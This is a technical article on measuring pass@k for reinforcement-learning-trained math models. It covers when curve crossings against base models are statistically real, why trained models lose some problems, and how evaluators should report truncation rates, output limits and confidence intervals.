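Like the variance of accuracy, the variance of the difference between two models' pass@k has two parts. One comes from differences between problems, since training helps on some and hurts on others. The other comes from drawing a limited number of samples per problem. Adding samples reduces only the second part, while adding problems reduces both.

Yang compared two ways of dividing about a million samples from DeepScaleR and its base at 16,000 tokens. He simulated each design many times, using a model he had fitted to the real data. The test detected the loss in 88% of simulations with 4,000 problems and 128 samples per problem from each model, and in 49% with 1,000 problems and 512 samples each. The number of samples per problem still has to be at least as large as the largest k of interest, but beyond that, additional samples are more useful on new problems.

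The simulations also show how many problems are needed to detect a small loss. The last column gives the smallest design Yang found with at least an 80% chance of showing that the RL-trained model falls behind at some k.

| Comparison | Problems tested | Loss at the largest k | Chance of a supported crossing | Design needed for 80% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepScaleR, 32,000 tokens | 1,060 | 1.9 points | 72% | 1,060 problems × 128 samples |
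| DeepScaleR, 16,000 tokens | 1,000 | 1.1 points | 52% | 4,000 × 128 |
| ProRL, 16,000 tokens | 1,000 | 0.9 points | 14% | 8,000 × 256 |
| One of Yang's own RL-trained models | 1,000 | 0.4 points | 4% | 32,000 × 256 |

These chances hold only if the fitted losses are the true ones. On that assumption, ProRL's crossing at 16,000 tokens had a 14% chance of passing the test, so its failure was likely whether or not the crossing was real.

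A single year of AIME, with 30 problems, could show that training raised accuracy at k = 1, but not whether a loss of 2.0 points at k = 128 was real. Judging from the band in the 1,060-problem test, the difference between DeepScaleR and its base at k = 128 had a standard deviation of about 21 points across problems. With the same variation, the standard error on 30 problems would be 3.8 points, nearly twice the loss. The lead of 7.6 points at k = 1 would still be about three standard errors from zero. HMMT, with 30 individual problems, would have the same limitation. At 30 problems a year, AIME would take 35 years to supply as many as Yang used.

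## Whether falling behind at large k means lost reasoning ability

On Yang's 1,060 competition problems, DeepScaleR and ProRL beat their shared base model at k = 1 but trailed it by about two points at k = 128. Researchers explain this kind of loss in three ways. Yue and colleagues argue that training narrows the range of problems a model can solve. A theoretical paper from October 2026 treats the loss as a necessary result of higher accuracy, which requires the model to do worse on some problems. Yang traces it to a small group of problems on which the models got much worse after training, while they improved on most problems of similar difficulty.

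A model can have a lower pass@128 after training and still be able to solve the same problems. If training cuts a problem's success rate from 5% to 0.5%, pass@128 drops from nearly 100% to 47%, but the model still solves the problem about once in 200 tries. More tries would not help if the rate dropped to zero.

### A price for higher accuracy

Liu (2026), in *There Is No Free Lunch in RLVR*, treats a language model as a mixture of strategies, such as setting up coordinates or looking for a counting argument. The model picks a strategy at random, with the same probabilities for every problem, and each strategy has its own chance of solving each problem. RL training makes the strategies that succeed most often on average more likely. The probabilities must add up to 1, so other strategies become less likely.

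Suppose that 60% of a benchmark's problems can be solved only with coordinates, which always work on them, and the other 40% only with a counting argument. The base model uses coordinates 60% of the time and counting 40%. Training changes these rates to 90% and 10%.

| k | Base model | After training |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.52 | 0.58 |
| 2 | 0.76 | 0.67 |
| 8 | 0.99 | 0.83 |
| 64 | 1.00 | 1.00 |

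Accuracy rises, but the base model is ahead by the second try. Liu proves that such a trade-off is unavoidable if each strategy is the only one that can solve some of the problems. Any change in how often the model uses each strategy must make at least one less likely, and the model is then less likely to solve the problems that depend on it.

It isn't enough for each strategy to be the best at something. In Liu's counterexample, two specialists always solve their own problem, solve each other's 90% of the time, and solve a third problem half the time. A generalist solves the first two problems 96% of the time and the third every time. Moving probability to the generalist from the first and second specialists in a 3:2 ratio leaves the first problem's success rate unchanged and improves the other two. Liu's result allows only a little overlap between strategies. If each of ten strategies solves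 its own problems 90% of the time, every other strategy must solve those problems less than 5% of the time. This is a demanding condition because contest problems often have several good solutions.

A crossing also requires that only strategies with below-average success can solve the base model's hardest problems. When Liu simulated 400 cases that met this condition, the curves crossed in all of them. In 400 cases that didn't meet it, performance on some problems still got worse, but the curves never crossed. Liu and Yang each prove that two pass@k curves can't cross more times than the models' Cover@τ curves.

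The main weakness of the argument is that the strategies, and their chances of solving each problem, never change. Training can only choose among them. It can't teach the model to make fewer algebra slips or find a new approach, so Liu's conclusion that RL cannot widen what a model can solve is close to an assumption. The argument also doesn't show that training destroys an ability, because no strategy's probability ever reaches zero. The trained model can still solve everything the base model could, given enough tries.

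Liu trained no language models and relies instead on pass@k figures that another researcher, Zhou, had published for a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model. After ordinary RL training, the model led its base version by 14.9 points at k = 1 and 3.0 at k = 64, but trailed it by 0.8 at k = 256. When trained with a method meant to keep its answers varied, it stayed ahead at every k up to 256. Liu argues that this method only postpones the crossing, but does not say at what k it would happen, which makes the claim hard to refute.

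### The problems that dropped to zero

Yang's data show which problems the trained models lost. Each model has 128 samples, so the difference between the curves at k = 128 depends only on how many problems each model solved at least once. Yang gives the number of problems that only the base model solved, and subtracting the difference in problems solved gives the number that only the trained model solved.

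| RL-trained model | Solved only by the base model | Solved only by the RL-trained model | Net change |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepScaleR-1.5B | 33 | 12 | −21 |
| ProRL-1.5B | 33 | 11 | −22 |
| AceReason-Nemotron-7B | 14 | 22 | +8 |
| Skywork-OR1-7B | 22 | 21 | −1 |

All four models lost some problems and gained others, partly by luck. If two models each solve a problem 1% of the time, there is a 40% chance that exactly one of them will solve it when each gets 128 tries.

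Yang reports that removing the 33 lost problems, which only the base model solved, turns DeepScaleR's 2.0-point deficit at k = 128 into a 1.2-point lead. This proves little, because DeepScaleR can't trail at k = 128 once those problems are gone. In a more informative control, he removed the 33 hardest problems that the base model had solved, chosen without looking at the trained model's results. The curves of both 1.5-billion-parameter models still crossed their base model's, so the loss doesn't come from the hardest problems in general.

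Training can raise a model's success rate on one problem and lower it on another that was equally hard for the base model. The base model solved two AIME 2024 problems in 14 of 128 tries each. ProRL solved one of them in 105 of 128 tries and the other in none. If ProRL had kept the base model's success rate on the second problem, 128 straight failures would have a probability of less than one in a million. The average success rate on the pair rose from 11% to 41%, but in 128 tries the base model solved both problems and ProRL solved only one.

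To estimate how much of the loss comes from this unevenness, Yang used a statistical model of the results and gave all problems of equal base difficulty the same success rate after training, namely their average. ProRL's crossing disappeared, and its 2.1-point deficit at k = 128 became a lead of 0.6. DeepScaleR's deficit shrank from 2.0 points to 0.5, so uneven effects account for about three-quarters of its loss. The rest comes from a lower average success rate on the hardest problems.

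The evidence is less clear for problems that the base model barely solved. It solved 27 problems exactly once in 128 tries. DeepScaleR failed 16 of them completely and ProRL failed 12. A model with an unchanged success rate of 1 in 128 would also fail about 10 of the 27 in another 128 tries, so ProRL's failures are close to what chance would produce. Some of the base model's single successes may also have been lucky guesses. The improvements are harder to attribute to chance, because on the problems that each trained model still solved, its median success rate was seven times the base model's.

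### A repeated wrong answer

On the lost problems, the trained models kept giving the same wrong answer. The most common wrong answer made up 51% to 58% of their answers, compared with 32% on similarly hard problems that they still solved. In half of the cases, it was also the base model's most common wrong answer. Truncation doesn't explain the losses, because more than 99% of the trained models' answers to these problems ended normally with a boxed result. Yang also found no correct answers that the checker had missed.

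Yang's explanation is that training reinforces the answer a model already gives most often. GRPO provides no learning signal when every sample in a group is wrong, and at a success rate of 1%, 92% of groups of eight contain no correct answer. Meanwhile, training on other problems makes the model's most common answer more frequent and the rare correct solutions rarer. Liu's shared strategies could explain why two equally hard problems diverge, but not why the failed attempts converge on one wrong answer.

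In one case, a trained model gave 89/125 in 125 of 128 answers to an olympiad problem whose answer is 179/250. The correct solution has to account for overlapping regions. The model's reasoning identified the overlap, then expressed doubt and returned to 89/125. Because the model found the key idea, "lost reasoning ability" is not quite the right description, although its wrong answer is just as unhelpful to someone who needs the right one.

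Yang took nine problems that ProRL kept failing, gave it the opening of a correct solution by the base model for each, and let it continue. With 128 tokens of correct reasoning, none of 288 continuations reached the right answer. With 2,048 tokens, 6 of 256 did, and with 4,096 tokens, nearly the whole solution, 44 of 256 did. These nine were the most persistent failures, so the other problems ProRL lost are probably easier to recover.

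Extra tries also recovered some problems. In an earlier test with a 16,000-token limit, ProRL had dropped to zero on 22 problems. When Yang gave it 4,352 tries at each, it solved nine at least once. It never solved the other 13, which puts its success rate on each of those below about 0.07%, a complete loss for practical purposes. This supports the view that training narrows what a model can solve, but only on about 2% of all the problems.

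### Reinforcement learning and worked solutions up to k = 4,096

Public RL-trained models differ in many ways, so Yang also trained five versions of one small model, Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B. He trained four with GRPO for 100 updates on a pool of 8,000 problems, using different group sizes or a weaker penalty for drifting from the base model. He trained the fifth with supervised fine-tuning (SFT), which teaches a model to imitate worked solutions, on the 1,405 problems in the pool that had them. These are the five models whose pass@k he had tried to forecast, and he tested them on the same 3,000 problems up to k = 4,096.

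| Training | Falls behind the base model at k = | Difference at k = 4,096 (points) | 95% simultaneous band | p-value for falling behind |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GRPO, groups of 4 | 214 | −0.33 | −0.97 to +0.30 | 0.043 |
| GRPO, groups of 8 | 178 | −0.57 | −1.22 to +0.09 | 0.008 |
| GRPO, groups of 16 | 234 | −0.53 | −1.21 to +0.14 | 0.045 |
| GRPO, groups of 4, weaker penalty | 216 | −0.47 | −1.10 to +0.17 | 0.075 |
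| SFT | Never | +0.80 | +0.23 to +1.37 | 1.00 |

All four GRPO models fell behind near k = 200 and stayed behind, but only the one with groups of eight met Yang's criterion for a supported crossing. At k = 4,096 the four models trailed by 10 to 17 problems out of 3,000, and all four bands include zero. The SFT model led by 24 problems there, although its lead at k = 1 was smaller, at 12 points compared with 23 for GRPO with groups of eight.

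In a separate test with 256 samples for each of 1,000 problems, the base model gave an average of 18.2 different answers per problem, the SFT model 8.6 and the GRPO models about 4. The most common answer made up 51% of the base model's answers, 69% of the SFT model's and 83% to 85% of the GRPO models'. GRPO therefore concentrated the answers much more than SFT did, which is consistent with Yang's account of the lost problems.

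Output limits may also matter here. Yang ran the 1,000-problem test with a limit of 3,072 tokens, and in another of his comparisons, at about that limit, the same base model ran out of tokens in 12.8% of its answers. If that also happened on the 3,000 problems, some of the SFT model's small lead could come from finishing more often, and the GRPO models' true deficits would probably be larger. The training was also short, with 17 to 30 times fewer updates than DeepScaleR or ProRL.

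### CurveRL

Some 2026 training methods reportedly keep a model ahead of its base at large k. *CurveRL* (Sun, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) changes how much each training problem counts. GRPO in effect gives the most weight to problems that the model almost always or almost never solves. CurveRL instead ranks each problem's success rate against those in the last ten batches, and gives more weight to problems near the bottom of the ranking and to those whose success rate many other problems share.

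The experiment trained two Qwen3 base models on about 53,000 problems and compared CurveRL with GRPO and with MaxRL, which weights each problem by 1/p. Each cell shows pass@1, then pass@64, in percent.

| Model | AIME 2025 | HMMT February 2025 | HMMT February 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-1.7B-Base | 3.1 / 34.6 | 0.2 / 10.6 | 1.1 / 14.1 |
| with GRPO | 4.8 / 29.3 | 0.5 / 10.0 | 3.8 / 15.5 |
| with MaxRL | 6.7 / 36.5 | 1.3 / 18.4 | 3.2 / 17.7 |
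| with CurveRL | 7.7 / 40.9 | 1.7 / 19.3 | 3.0 / 21.0 |
| Qwen3-4B-Base | 6.9 / 44.3 | 1.0 / 22.5 | 3.0 / 20.6 |
| with GRPO | 19.1 / 48.6 | 5.8 / 19.0 | 9.9 / 27.2 |
| with MaxRL | 18.9 / 52.6 | 7.9 / 27.8 | 11.8 / 33.9 |
| with CurveRL | 19.6 / 55.6 | 9.0 / 32.4 | 11.9 / 40.9 |

The larger model's 11-point gain over its base on AIME 2025 amounts to only three or four problems. If a trained model gained five of 30 problems and lost two, the net gain of 10 points would have a standard error of nearly nine points. The consistency of the results is better evidence, since CurveRL's pass@64 was above the base model's on all five benchmarks in the main results, at both model sizes. The gains on HMMT are also harder to attribute to guessing than those on AIME.

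Sun and colleagues drew pass@k curves up to k = 1,024 for the smaller model and 512 for the larger one. At larger k, CurveRL was above the base model in nine of the ten comparisons. The paper estimated pass@k by drawing samples with replacement, which biases it downward. If a problem has one success in 2,048 samples, this method gives a pass@1,024 of about 39%, while calculating the fraction of 1,024-sample subsets that contain the success gives 50%. The bias is larger for the model that relies more on rare successes, probably the base model, but it is negligible at k = 64.

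The main results table has no truncation rates or error bars. Training limited output to 4,096 tokens. If the tests used a similar limit, the base models may often have run out of tokens, and some of CurveRL's gain over them could come from learning to finish. This would not explain CurveRL's lead over MaxRL and GRPO, which trained under the same limit, though its lead over MaxRL on AIME 2025 was only one problem.

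### Curriculum reinforcement learning

A model trained with GRPO learns nothing from a group of answers that are all wrong. To get around this, Cai, Fang and colleagues (2026), in *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, give the model 256 tries at each training problem and pick a few that it solves very rarely or never. A stronger model writes solutions to these, between 20 and 43 per round, and the original model trains on them before the next round of RL. They report that three rounds of this raised pass@256 by an average of 9.8 points over the base models on AIME 2024, AIME 2025 and MATH500, while ordinary RL lowered it by 0.5. They did not test on HMMT.

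They sorted the training problems by how many tries the model needed. For Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, the counts changed as follows:

| Stage | 1 try | 2–8 tries | 9–32 tries | 33–256 tries | Not solved in 256 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 141 | 970 | 526 | 198 | 113 |
| After round 1 | 1,070 | 689 | 68 | 80 | 41 |
| After round 2 | 1,201 | 570 | 57 | 77 | 43 |
| After round 3 | 1,248 | 535 | 49 | 71 | 45 |

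The first round brought most of the gain. Later rounds made more problems easy but did not reduce the number of unsolved ones. By the end, 77 of the 113 initially unsolved problems had become solvable and nine solvable ones had become unsolved. These are training problems, so the results show how the curve changed during training but not whether the gains carry over to new problems.

On AIME, pass@256 in percent was:

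| Model | 2024: base | 2024: ordinary RL | 2024: curriculum | 2025: base | 2025: ordinary RL | 2025: curriculum |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | 46.7 | 50.0 | 60.0 | 53.3 | 53.3 | 63.3 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 40.0 | 26.7 | 52.2 | 26.7 | 26.7 | 45.6 |
| Qwen3-8B | 23.3 | 36.7 | 50.0 | 12.2 | 36.7 | 33.3 |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 53.3 | 36.7 | 60.0 | 20.0 | 10.0 | 20.0 |
| DeepSeek-R1-0528-Qwen3-8B | 16.7 | 13.3 | 20.0 | 10.0 | 13.3 | 16.7 |

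Cai and colleagues report no output limit, truncation rates or error bars, and some of their base scores are suspiciously low. Their Qwen3-8B solved none of the AIME 2024 problems at k = 1 and only 20.3% of MATH500. Althoubi measured 72.2% on AIME and at least 95.7% on MATH500 for a model of the same name, run with long output limits and reasoning on. Both before and after training, the DeepSeek model's pass@256 on AIME is below the 22.6% that random guessing would reach. A model can score that low if most of its samples end without an answer. Much of the gain for these two models may therefore come from learning to finish or to format answers, which would also explain why ordinary RL helped Qwen3-8B so much.

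Some of the figures also conflict. A second table lists the curriculum-trained Llama model's pass@256 on AIME 2024 as 50.0%, which would put it below its base model. For Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, Cai's team count 86 test problems that the base model never solved, but its pass@256 scores imply 53.

Even if the gains on the other models hold up, they don't show that RL alone can extend the range of problems a model can solve. The curriculum includes worked solutions from a stronger model, and in Yang's experiments, training on worked solutions kept a model ahead of its base without any RL.

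## How to report pass@k and truncation when comparing models

When results omit the output limit and truncation rate, as those from Cai's team do, readers can't be sure whether a model reasons better or just finishes its answers more often. Evaluators could prevent this by adding a few columns to the results table, since they already have each sample's length, stop reason and verdict.

### What evaluators publish now

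In MathArena, Dekoninck and colleagues publish more than most evaluators, putting the questions, model outputs, settings and costs on a public website so anyone can recount the results. Where possible, they also reproduce a developer's reported score before releasing their own, and look into any discrepancy.

MathArena draws four samples per problem, which is enough to estimate accuracy but not a pass@k curve. Balunovic and colleagues calculate a 95% interval for each score by treating every answer as a separate trial. GPT-5 averaged 91.3% over 130 problems, or 520 answers, with an interval of plus or minus 2.4 points.

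The MathArena interval is too wide for estimating how much a model's score would vary on the same problems, and too narrow for estimating how much it would vary on new problems of the same kind. Suppose a model has an average success rate of 0.5, with a standard deviation of 0.4 between problems, and is tested four times on each of 30 problems. Treating the 120 answers as independent trials, as this interval does, gives a standard error of 4.6 percentage points. The correct standard error is 2.7 points if the model attempts the same 30 problems again and 7.8 points if it attempts 30 new ones.

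Developers' own reports vary in how much detail they give. SKT's report on A.X K2 states the number of samples, the output limit and the rule for truncated answers, while *CurveRL* gives its main results without truncation rates.

Jang and colleagues reported average answer lengths along with accuracy, which few papers do, but their main text doesn't give an output limit or truncation rate. Both could matter, because their base model averaged 16,300 tokens per answer. In Althoubi's tests, Qwen3-8B averaged about 16,000 tokens on AIME and hit a 32,768-token limit in 9.2% of its answers. Jang's method raised accuracy from 71.1% to 74.5%, a smaller gain than the truncation rate in Althoubi's tests, and it also trained the model to be more concise. If Jang's test had a limit of about 32,000 tokens, some of the gain could have come from the model finishing more of its answers.

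### Published recommendations

Yang ends *When Pass@k Crossovers Are Real* with five recommendations, and four of them follow directly from his tests:

- Report the output limit and both models' truncation rates, and check whether a higher limit changes the comparison.
- Draw enough samples to cover the largest k of interest, then spend the rest of the budget on more problems.
- Claim a crossing only if a simultaneous band supports both the early lead and the later loss.
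- Make claims about a value of k only after sampling at that k.

Yang also warns against describing the effect of training with one number. Some researchers plot each problem's success rate after training against its rate before, using log-odds, ln(p/(1 − p)), and fit a line. A slope above 1 would mean that training helps on easy problems and hurts on hard ones. Yang recommends first splitting each problem's samples into two halves. If one line described every problem, a problem would fall on opposite sides of the line in the two halves about as often as on the same side. For ProRL, the distances from the line in the two halves had a correlation of 0.89, and none of Yang's 20 datasets fitted a single curve. When he allowed equally hard problems to respond differently to training, ProRL's slope fell from 1.81 to 0.84, which reverses the conclusion about hard problems.

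Verma recommends checking the truncation rate first when a score is surprisingly low. If the rate is high, the evaluator should raise the limit on answer length and rerun the test. If it is near zero, the cause is more likely to be the prompt, the program that extracts the answer, or the model. He recommends reporting every score with the limit, the distribution of actual answer lengths, the share of answers that hit the limit, and the conditions that make the software stop generating.

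To choose the token limit, Verma raises it on a separate set of problems until truncation is near zero and accuracy has almost stopped rising. On 512 GSM8K problems, raising the limit from 256 to 1,024 tokens corrected 197 of Qwen3-8B's answers and made no correct answers wrong. On all 1,319 problems, raising it from 1,024 to 4,096 changed seven final answers but corrected none, so 1,024 was enough.

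Verma also scored one saved set of answers with three different rules for extracting the final number from the text, and got 54.6%, 87.9% and 90.4%. Accuracy comparisons between models should use the same extraction rule, and the report should state it.

Contest problems are often too hard for evaluators to meet Verma's target of near-zero truncation. Rashid and Kellis raised the limit repeatedly and still had a truncation rate of 31%. An evaluator in that position has to decide how much truncation to tolerate.

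Wang, Yu and Zhang (2026), in *Beyond Fixed Benchmarks and Worst-Case Attacks*, multiply the truncation rate by the gap between the pass rates of finished and truncated answers, and flag a result if the product is 0.04 or more. They tested nine models on four kinds of task, such as refusing harmful requests and following instructions, and the rule flagged only one of the 36 results. Qwen3-30B-A3B hit the length limit in 22.9% of its answers to harmful requests, and those answers passed 44 percentage points less often than the others, for a product of 0.10. The cause was a fault in the model, which sometimes got stuck producing endless accent marks.

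The product equals the score with truncated answers dropped minus the score with them included. On AIME, where truncated answers count as wrong, Qwen3-8B's scores in Althoubi's test were 79.5% and 72.2%, so the product is 0.073 and the rule would flag the result.

The rule has two weaknesses for contest mathematics. Wang, Yu and Zhang took the threshold from the noise in their own difficulty scale, so 0.04 has no special meaning on AIME. They also describe the product as a worst case, but it assumes only that truncated answers would have passed as often as finished ones. If the limit cuts off half of a weak model's answers and 6% of the others are correct, the product is 0.03, so the model passes the check.

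For two models, it is simpler to compare the lead with the trailing model's truncation rate, which is the most its accuracy could rise. In Yang's test with a 32,768-token limit, ProRL led its base model by 11.4 points at k = 1. The limit cut off 7.8% of the base model's answers, so ProRL would still lead even if all of them had been correct. AceReason-Nemotron and Skywork-OR1 would also keep their leads, but DeepScaleR's lead was only 7.6 points and could disappear.

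Li, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *Ask, Relax, or Act?*, show how to report bounds on a truncated score. They tested whether models know when to act and when to ask a question first. OpenAI's GPT-OSS-120B did not finish 92 of its 4,320 answers. Li's team counted these as failures of delivery, not of reasoning, and reported the bounds separately from the results for finished answers. The model often chose the right kind of response but got the details wrong. This gap would remain even if all 92 unfinished answers had been fully correct, so truncation can't explain it.

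Rashid and Kellis now read the stop reasons after every run and report truncation separately for each condition. They do the same for judge models, after one reasoning model used 24,000 tokens on a single query without giving a verdict. A judge without a reasoning mode then finished 2,354 queries with truncation rates between 0.1% and 0.9%. Reports of CoT-Pass@K should therefore include the judge's truncation rate.

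### What to report for each model

These recommendations, together with the earlier results on guessing and noise, suggest a short list:

- the problems used, by contest and year, with any that the evaluator dropped
- the number of samples per problem, and the temperature and top-p
- the output limit, whether it covers hidden reasoning, and how truncated answers count
- pass@1 with an interval that treats problems, not samples, as the unit
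- pass@k at a few values of k, none larger than the number of samples per problem
- the truncation rate, overall and for each problem
- the lowest and highest pass@1 that the truncated answers allow
- the same results at double the output limit

To compute a confidence interval, the evaluator calculates the share of correct answers on each problem and uses how much those shares vary between problems. When two models have attempted the same problems, the evaluator should compute the interval for the difference between the models, using the difference in their shares on each problem.

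The truncation rate for each problem matters because an overall rate of 5% can mean 50% on the few hardest problems, which determine pass@k. The easiest way to report it is a small file with one row per problem, giving the number of samples, correct answers and truncated answers. From it, readers can calculate every score on the list themselves. Yang released such counts, along with a program that calculates his simultaneous bands.

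Evaluators should also describe failures in terms of the number of tries, as "not solved in 16 tries" and not as "unsolvable".

### When a large k is worth reporting

Pass@k at large k is worth reporting when someone can check the answers, as with unit tests or Lean proofs.

Pass@k also helps researchers who train models. In GRPO with groups of eight samples, pass@8 on the training problems is the expected share of groups that contain at least one correct answer, and the model learns nothing from groups without one.

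The largest sensible k depends on how easily a model could guess the answer, so pass@k is unsuitable for multiple-choice questions. On AIME, keeping a guesser's score below 5% limits k to 51 if the guesser picks at random from all 1,000 possible answers, or to 5 if it can narrow them to 100. At larger k, someone should check the correct solutions to rarely solved problems for guessing. HMMT answers are generally harder to guess, which allows a larger k, but some are small whole numbers, so rare successes still need checking.

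For the leading models, pass@k barely rises with k, so the share of problems solved in every sample is more informative.

### A worked comparison

Suppose an evaluator compares two models on 30 AIME problems and 30 HMMT problems, with 16 samples per problem. Model E writes short solutions and Model F writes long ones. The evaluator first sets a limit of 16,000 tokens, then continues every truncated answer up to 32,000. To simplify the arithmetic, the problems are divided into groups, and all problems within a group have identical results. The table gives the number of correct or truncated answers out of 16 for each problem in the group.

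| Contest | Problems in group | E correct | F correct, 16,000 | F correct, 32,000 | F truncated, 16,000 | F truncated, 32,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AIME | 14 | 16 | 16 | 16 | 0 | 0 |
| AIME | 6 | 14 | 11 | 15 | 5 | 0 |
| AIME | 5 | 8 | 6 | 13 | 9 | 1 |
| AIME | 3 | 2 | 1 | 6 | 12 | 2 |
| AIME | 2 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 14 | 4 |
| HMMT | 8 | 16 | 16 | 16 | 0 | 0 |
| HMMT | 7 | 12 | 9 | 14 | 6 | 0 |
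| HMMT | 6 | 6 | 4 | 10 | 10 | 1 |
| HMMT | 5 | 1 | 1 | 4 | 12 | 2 |
| HMMT | 4 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 14 | 4 |

Model E rarely hits the token limit. A 16,000-token limit cuts off 6 of its 480 AIME answers and 13 of its 480 HMMT answers, and a 32,000-token limit cuts off 2 and 5. None of the answers that finish between the two limits is correct, so E has the same number of correct answers at both.

At 16,000 tokens, Model F has 14 × 16 + 6 × 11 + 5 × 6 + 3 × 1 = 323 correct answers on AIME, which is 67.3% of 480. The limit cut off 139 answers, or 29.0%. If all of those had been correct, F's accuracy would be 96.3%.

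With 16 samples, the group-counting formula for pass@8 gives a problem a score of 0.5 if one sample is correct, 0.77 if two are, 0.96 if four are, and almost 1 if six or more are. For Model F on AIME at 16,000 tokens, pass@8 is (14 + 6 + 5 × 0.997 + 3 × 0.5)/30, or 88.3%.

The full results, in percent, are:

| Contest and limit | Model | pass@1 (95% interval) | Truncation rate | Possible pass@1 without a limit | pass@8 |
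|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AIME, 16,000 | E | 73.8 ± 13.1 | 1.3 | 73.8 to 75.0 | 91.0 |
| AIME, 16,000 | F | 67.3 ± 13.8 | 29.0 | 67.3 to 96.3 | 88.3 |
| AIME, 32,000 | E | 73.8 ± 13.1 | 0.4 | 73.8 to 74.2 | 91.0 |
| AIME, 32,000 | F | 83.1 ± 10.5 | 4.0 | 83.1 to 87.1 | 96.6 |
| HMMT, 16,000 | E | 52.7 ± 14.7 | 2.7 | 52.7 to 55.4 | 78.3 |
| HMMT, 16,000 | F | 45.8 ± 14.4 | 45.4 | 45.8 to 91.3 | 77.6 |
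| HMMT, 32,000 | E | 52.7 ± 14.7 | 1.0 | 52.7 to 53.8 | 78.3 |
| HMMT, 32,000 | F | 63.8 ± 13.6 | 6.7 | 63.8 to 70.4 | 86.0 |

The models' separate intervals overlap everywhere, but both models attempted the same problems, so the evaluator should look at the difference on each problem. On AIME at 32,000 tokens, Model F has the same number of correct answers as Model E on 14 problems, one more on 8, four more on 3 and five more on 5. The average difference is 9.4 points, with a standard deviation of 12.4. Dividing the standard deviation by √30 gives a standard error of 2.3 points. An interval of 2.05 standard errors on either side of the average, the usual factor for 30 problems, runs from 4.8 to 14.0 points.

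At 16,000 tokens, the same calculation puts Model E ahead by 6.5 points on AIME (interval 3.6 to 9.4) and by 6.9 points on HMMT (interval 3.8 to 10.0). Both intervals exclude zero, yet both leads reverse at the higher limit. The intervals cover noise from the choice of problems and samples, but they can't correct for a limit that cuts off one model far more than the other. The truncation rates gave a warning of this, since 29% of F's AIME answers were unfinished at 16,000 tokens.

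At 32,000 tokens, truncation can no longer reverse the order. F leads by 9.4 points on AIME and 11.0 on HMMT, and E's truncation rate is at most 1%. An evaluator could fairly publish this:

> Models E and F answered each of 30 AIME and 30 HMMT problems 16 times. With a limit of 32,000 tokens per answer, Model F was more accurate by 9.4 points on AIME (95% interval 4.8 to 14.0) and 11.0 points on HMMT (7.3 to 14.8). With a limit of 16,000 tokens, Model E was more accurate by 6.5 points on AIME and 6.9 points on HMMT, and the limit cut off 29% of Model F's answers on AIME and 45% on HMMT.

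The pass@8 results are less certain. On the four HMMT problems that Model F never solved, 16 of its 64 answers were still unfinished at 32,000 tokens. One correct answer on each of those problems would add 6.7 points to its pass@8. Model E solved five HMMT problems exactly once, and these account for 8.3 points of its 78.3% pass@8. If all five successes were lucky, discounting them would lower its score to about 70%. Reading those five solutions and continuing the 16 unfinished answers would remove most of the doubt.

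### Equal budgets or each model's own limit

Evaluators disagree about which output limit is fair. One option is to give every model the same limit, since a model that needs twice as many tokens costs more and takes longer to answer. This suits a user with a fixed budget. It also suits comparisons of two training methods, because the extra length may be an effect of the training.

MathArena instead uses the settings that each provider recommends, which suits a test of what each model can do. Since August 2026, Dekoninck and colleagues have extended this approach on their research benchmarks by running each model in its recommended coding tool, such as Codex for GPT-6 Astra and Claude Code for Claude Fable 5.1. In their comparisons, the choice of tool made little difference to overall performance.

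Reporting results at two token limits avoids much of the dispute. In the worked example, a reader limited to 16,000 tokens per answer should choose Model E, and one who can use 32,000 should choose Model F. Yang likewise argues that the limit is part of what a pass@k score measures, so a score reported without its limit is incomplete.

Models with the same token limit can also use different numbers of tokens at the same k. One of the alternative training methods that Jang and colleagues tested cut the average answer from 16,300 tokens to 6,200, but accuracy fell from 71.1% to 55.9%. For the same number of tokens, the model with shorter answers gets about 2.6 tries for each of the base model's. If someone can check the answers, the extra tries could make up for some of the lost accuracy. Plotting pass@k against the average number of tokens used in k tries, as well as against k, would show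 whether they do.

### What the extra runs cost

Raising the limit usually costs less than it seems, because providers charge only for the tokens a model writes. When Verma raised the limit on GSM8K from 1,024 to 4,096 tokens, the average answer grew only from 290 to 293 tokens. The extra cost is greater on hard contests, where many answers reach the limit. In the worked example, continuing Model F's 139 truncated AIME answers would take at most 2.2 million more tokens.

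Testing with more samples or more problems is expensive. In MathArena's 2025 tests, one pass through a contest cost an average of $4.83 with GPT-5 and $0.18 with xAI's Grok 4 Fast, whose average accuracy was within a point of GPT-5's. At those prices, 128 samples per problem would cost about $620 per contest for GPT-5 and $23 for Grok 4 Fast. A test the size of Yang's, with 1,060 problems and 128 samples each, would cost roughly $20,000 for GPT-5 and $750 for Grok 4 Fast. MathArena skipped the July 2026 edition of one of its benchmarks for lack of money.

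An evaluator on a small budget should give up large k first. They can instead run four samples per problem on several years of AIME and HMMT, put the newest year in its own column, report truncation rates, and do a second run at a higher token limit. These results support a clearer conclusion about accuracy than 128 samples on one year's 30 problems.

### Hosted models with hidden reasoning

Some items on the list are harder to provide for a model available only through a company's service. Raising the limit requires paying for a full rerun, and nobody outside the company can read the end of an unfinished answer to see whether the model was stuck in a loop.

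The stop reason and output token count are often still available, and they are enough for a truncation rate and a table of answer lengths. If the service gives neither, the evaluator can count empty and unusually short replies and report them as possible truncation. If a model often gives such replies, Balunovic and colleagues consider rerunning it through a different provider.

CoT-Pass@K is also limited for these models because a judge can check only the solution that the company shows, which may be a summary written after the model found its answer. An evaluator can still report whether that solution is valid, but should not present the result as a check of the model's reasoning.
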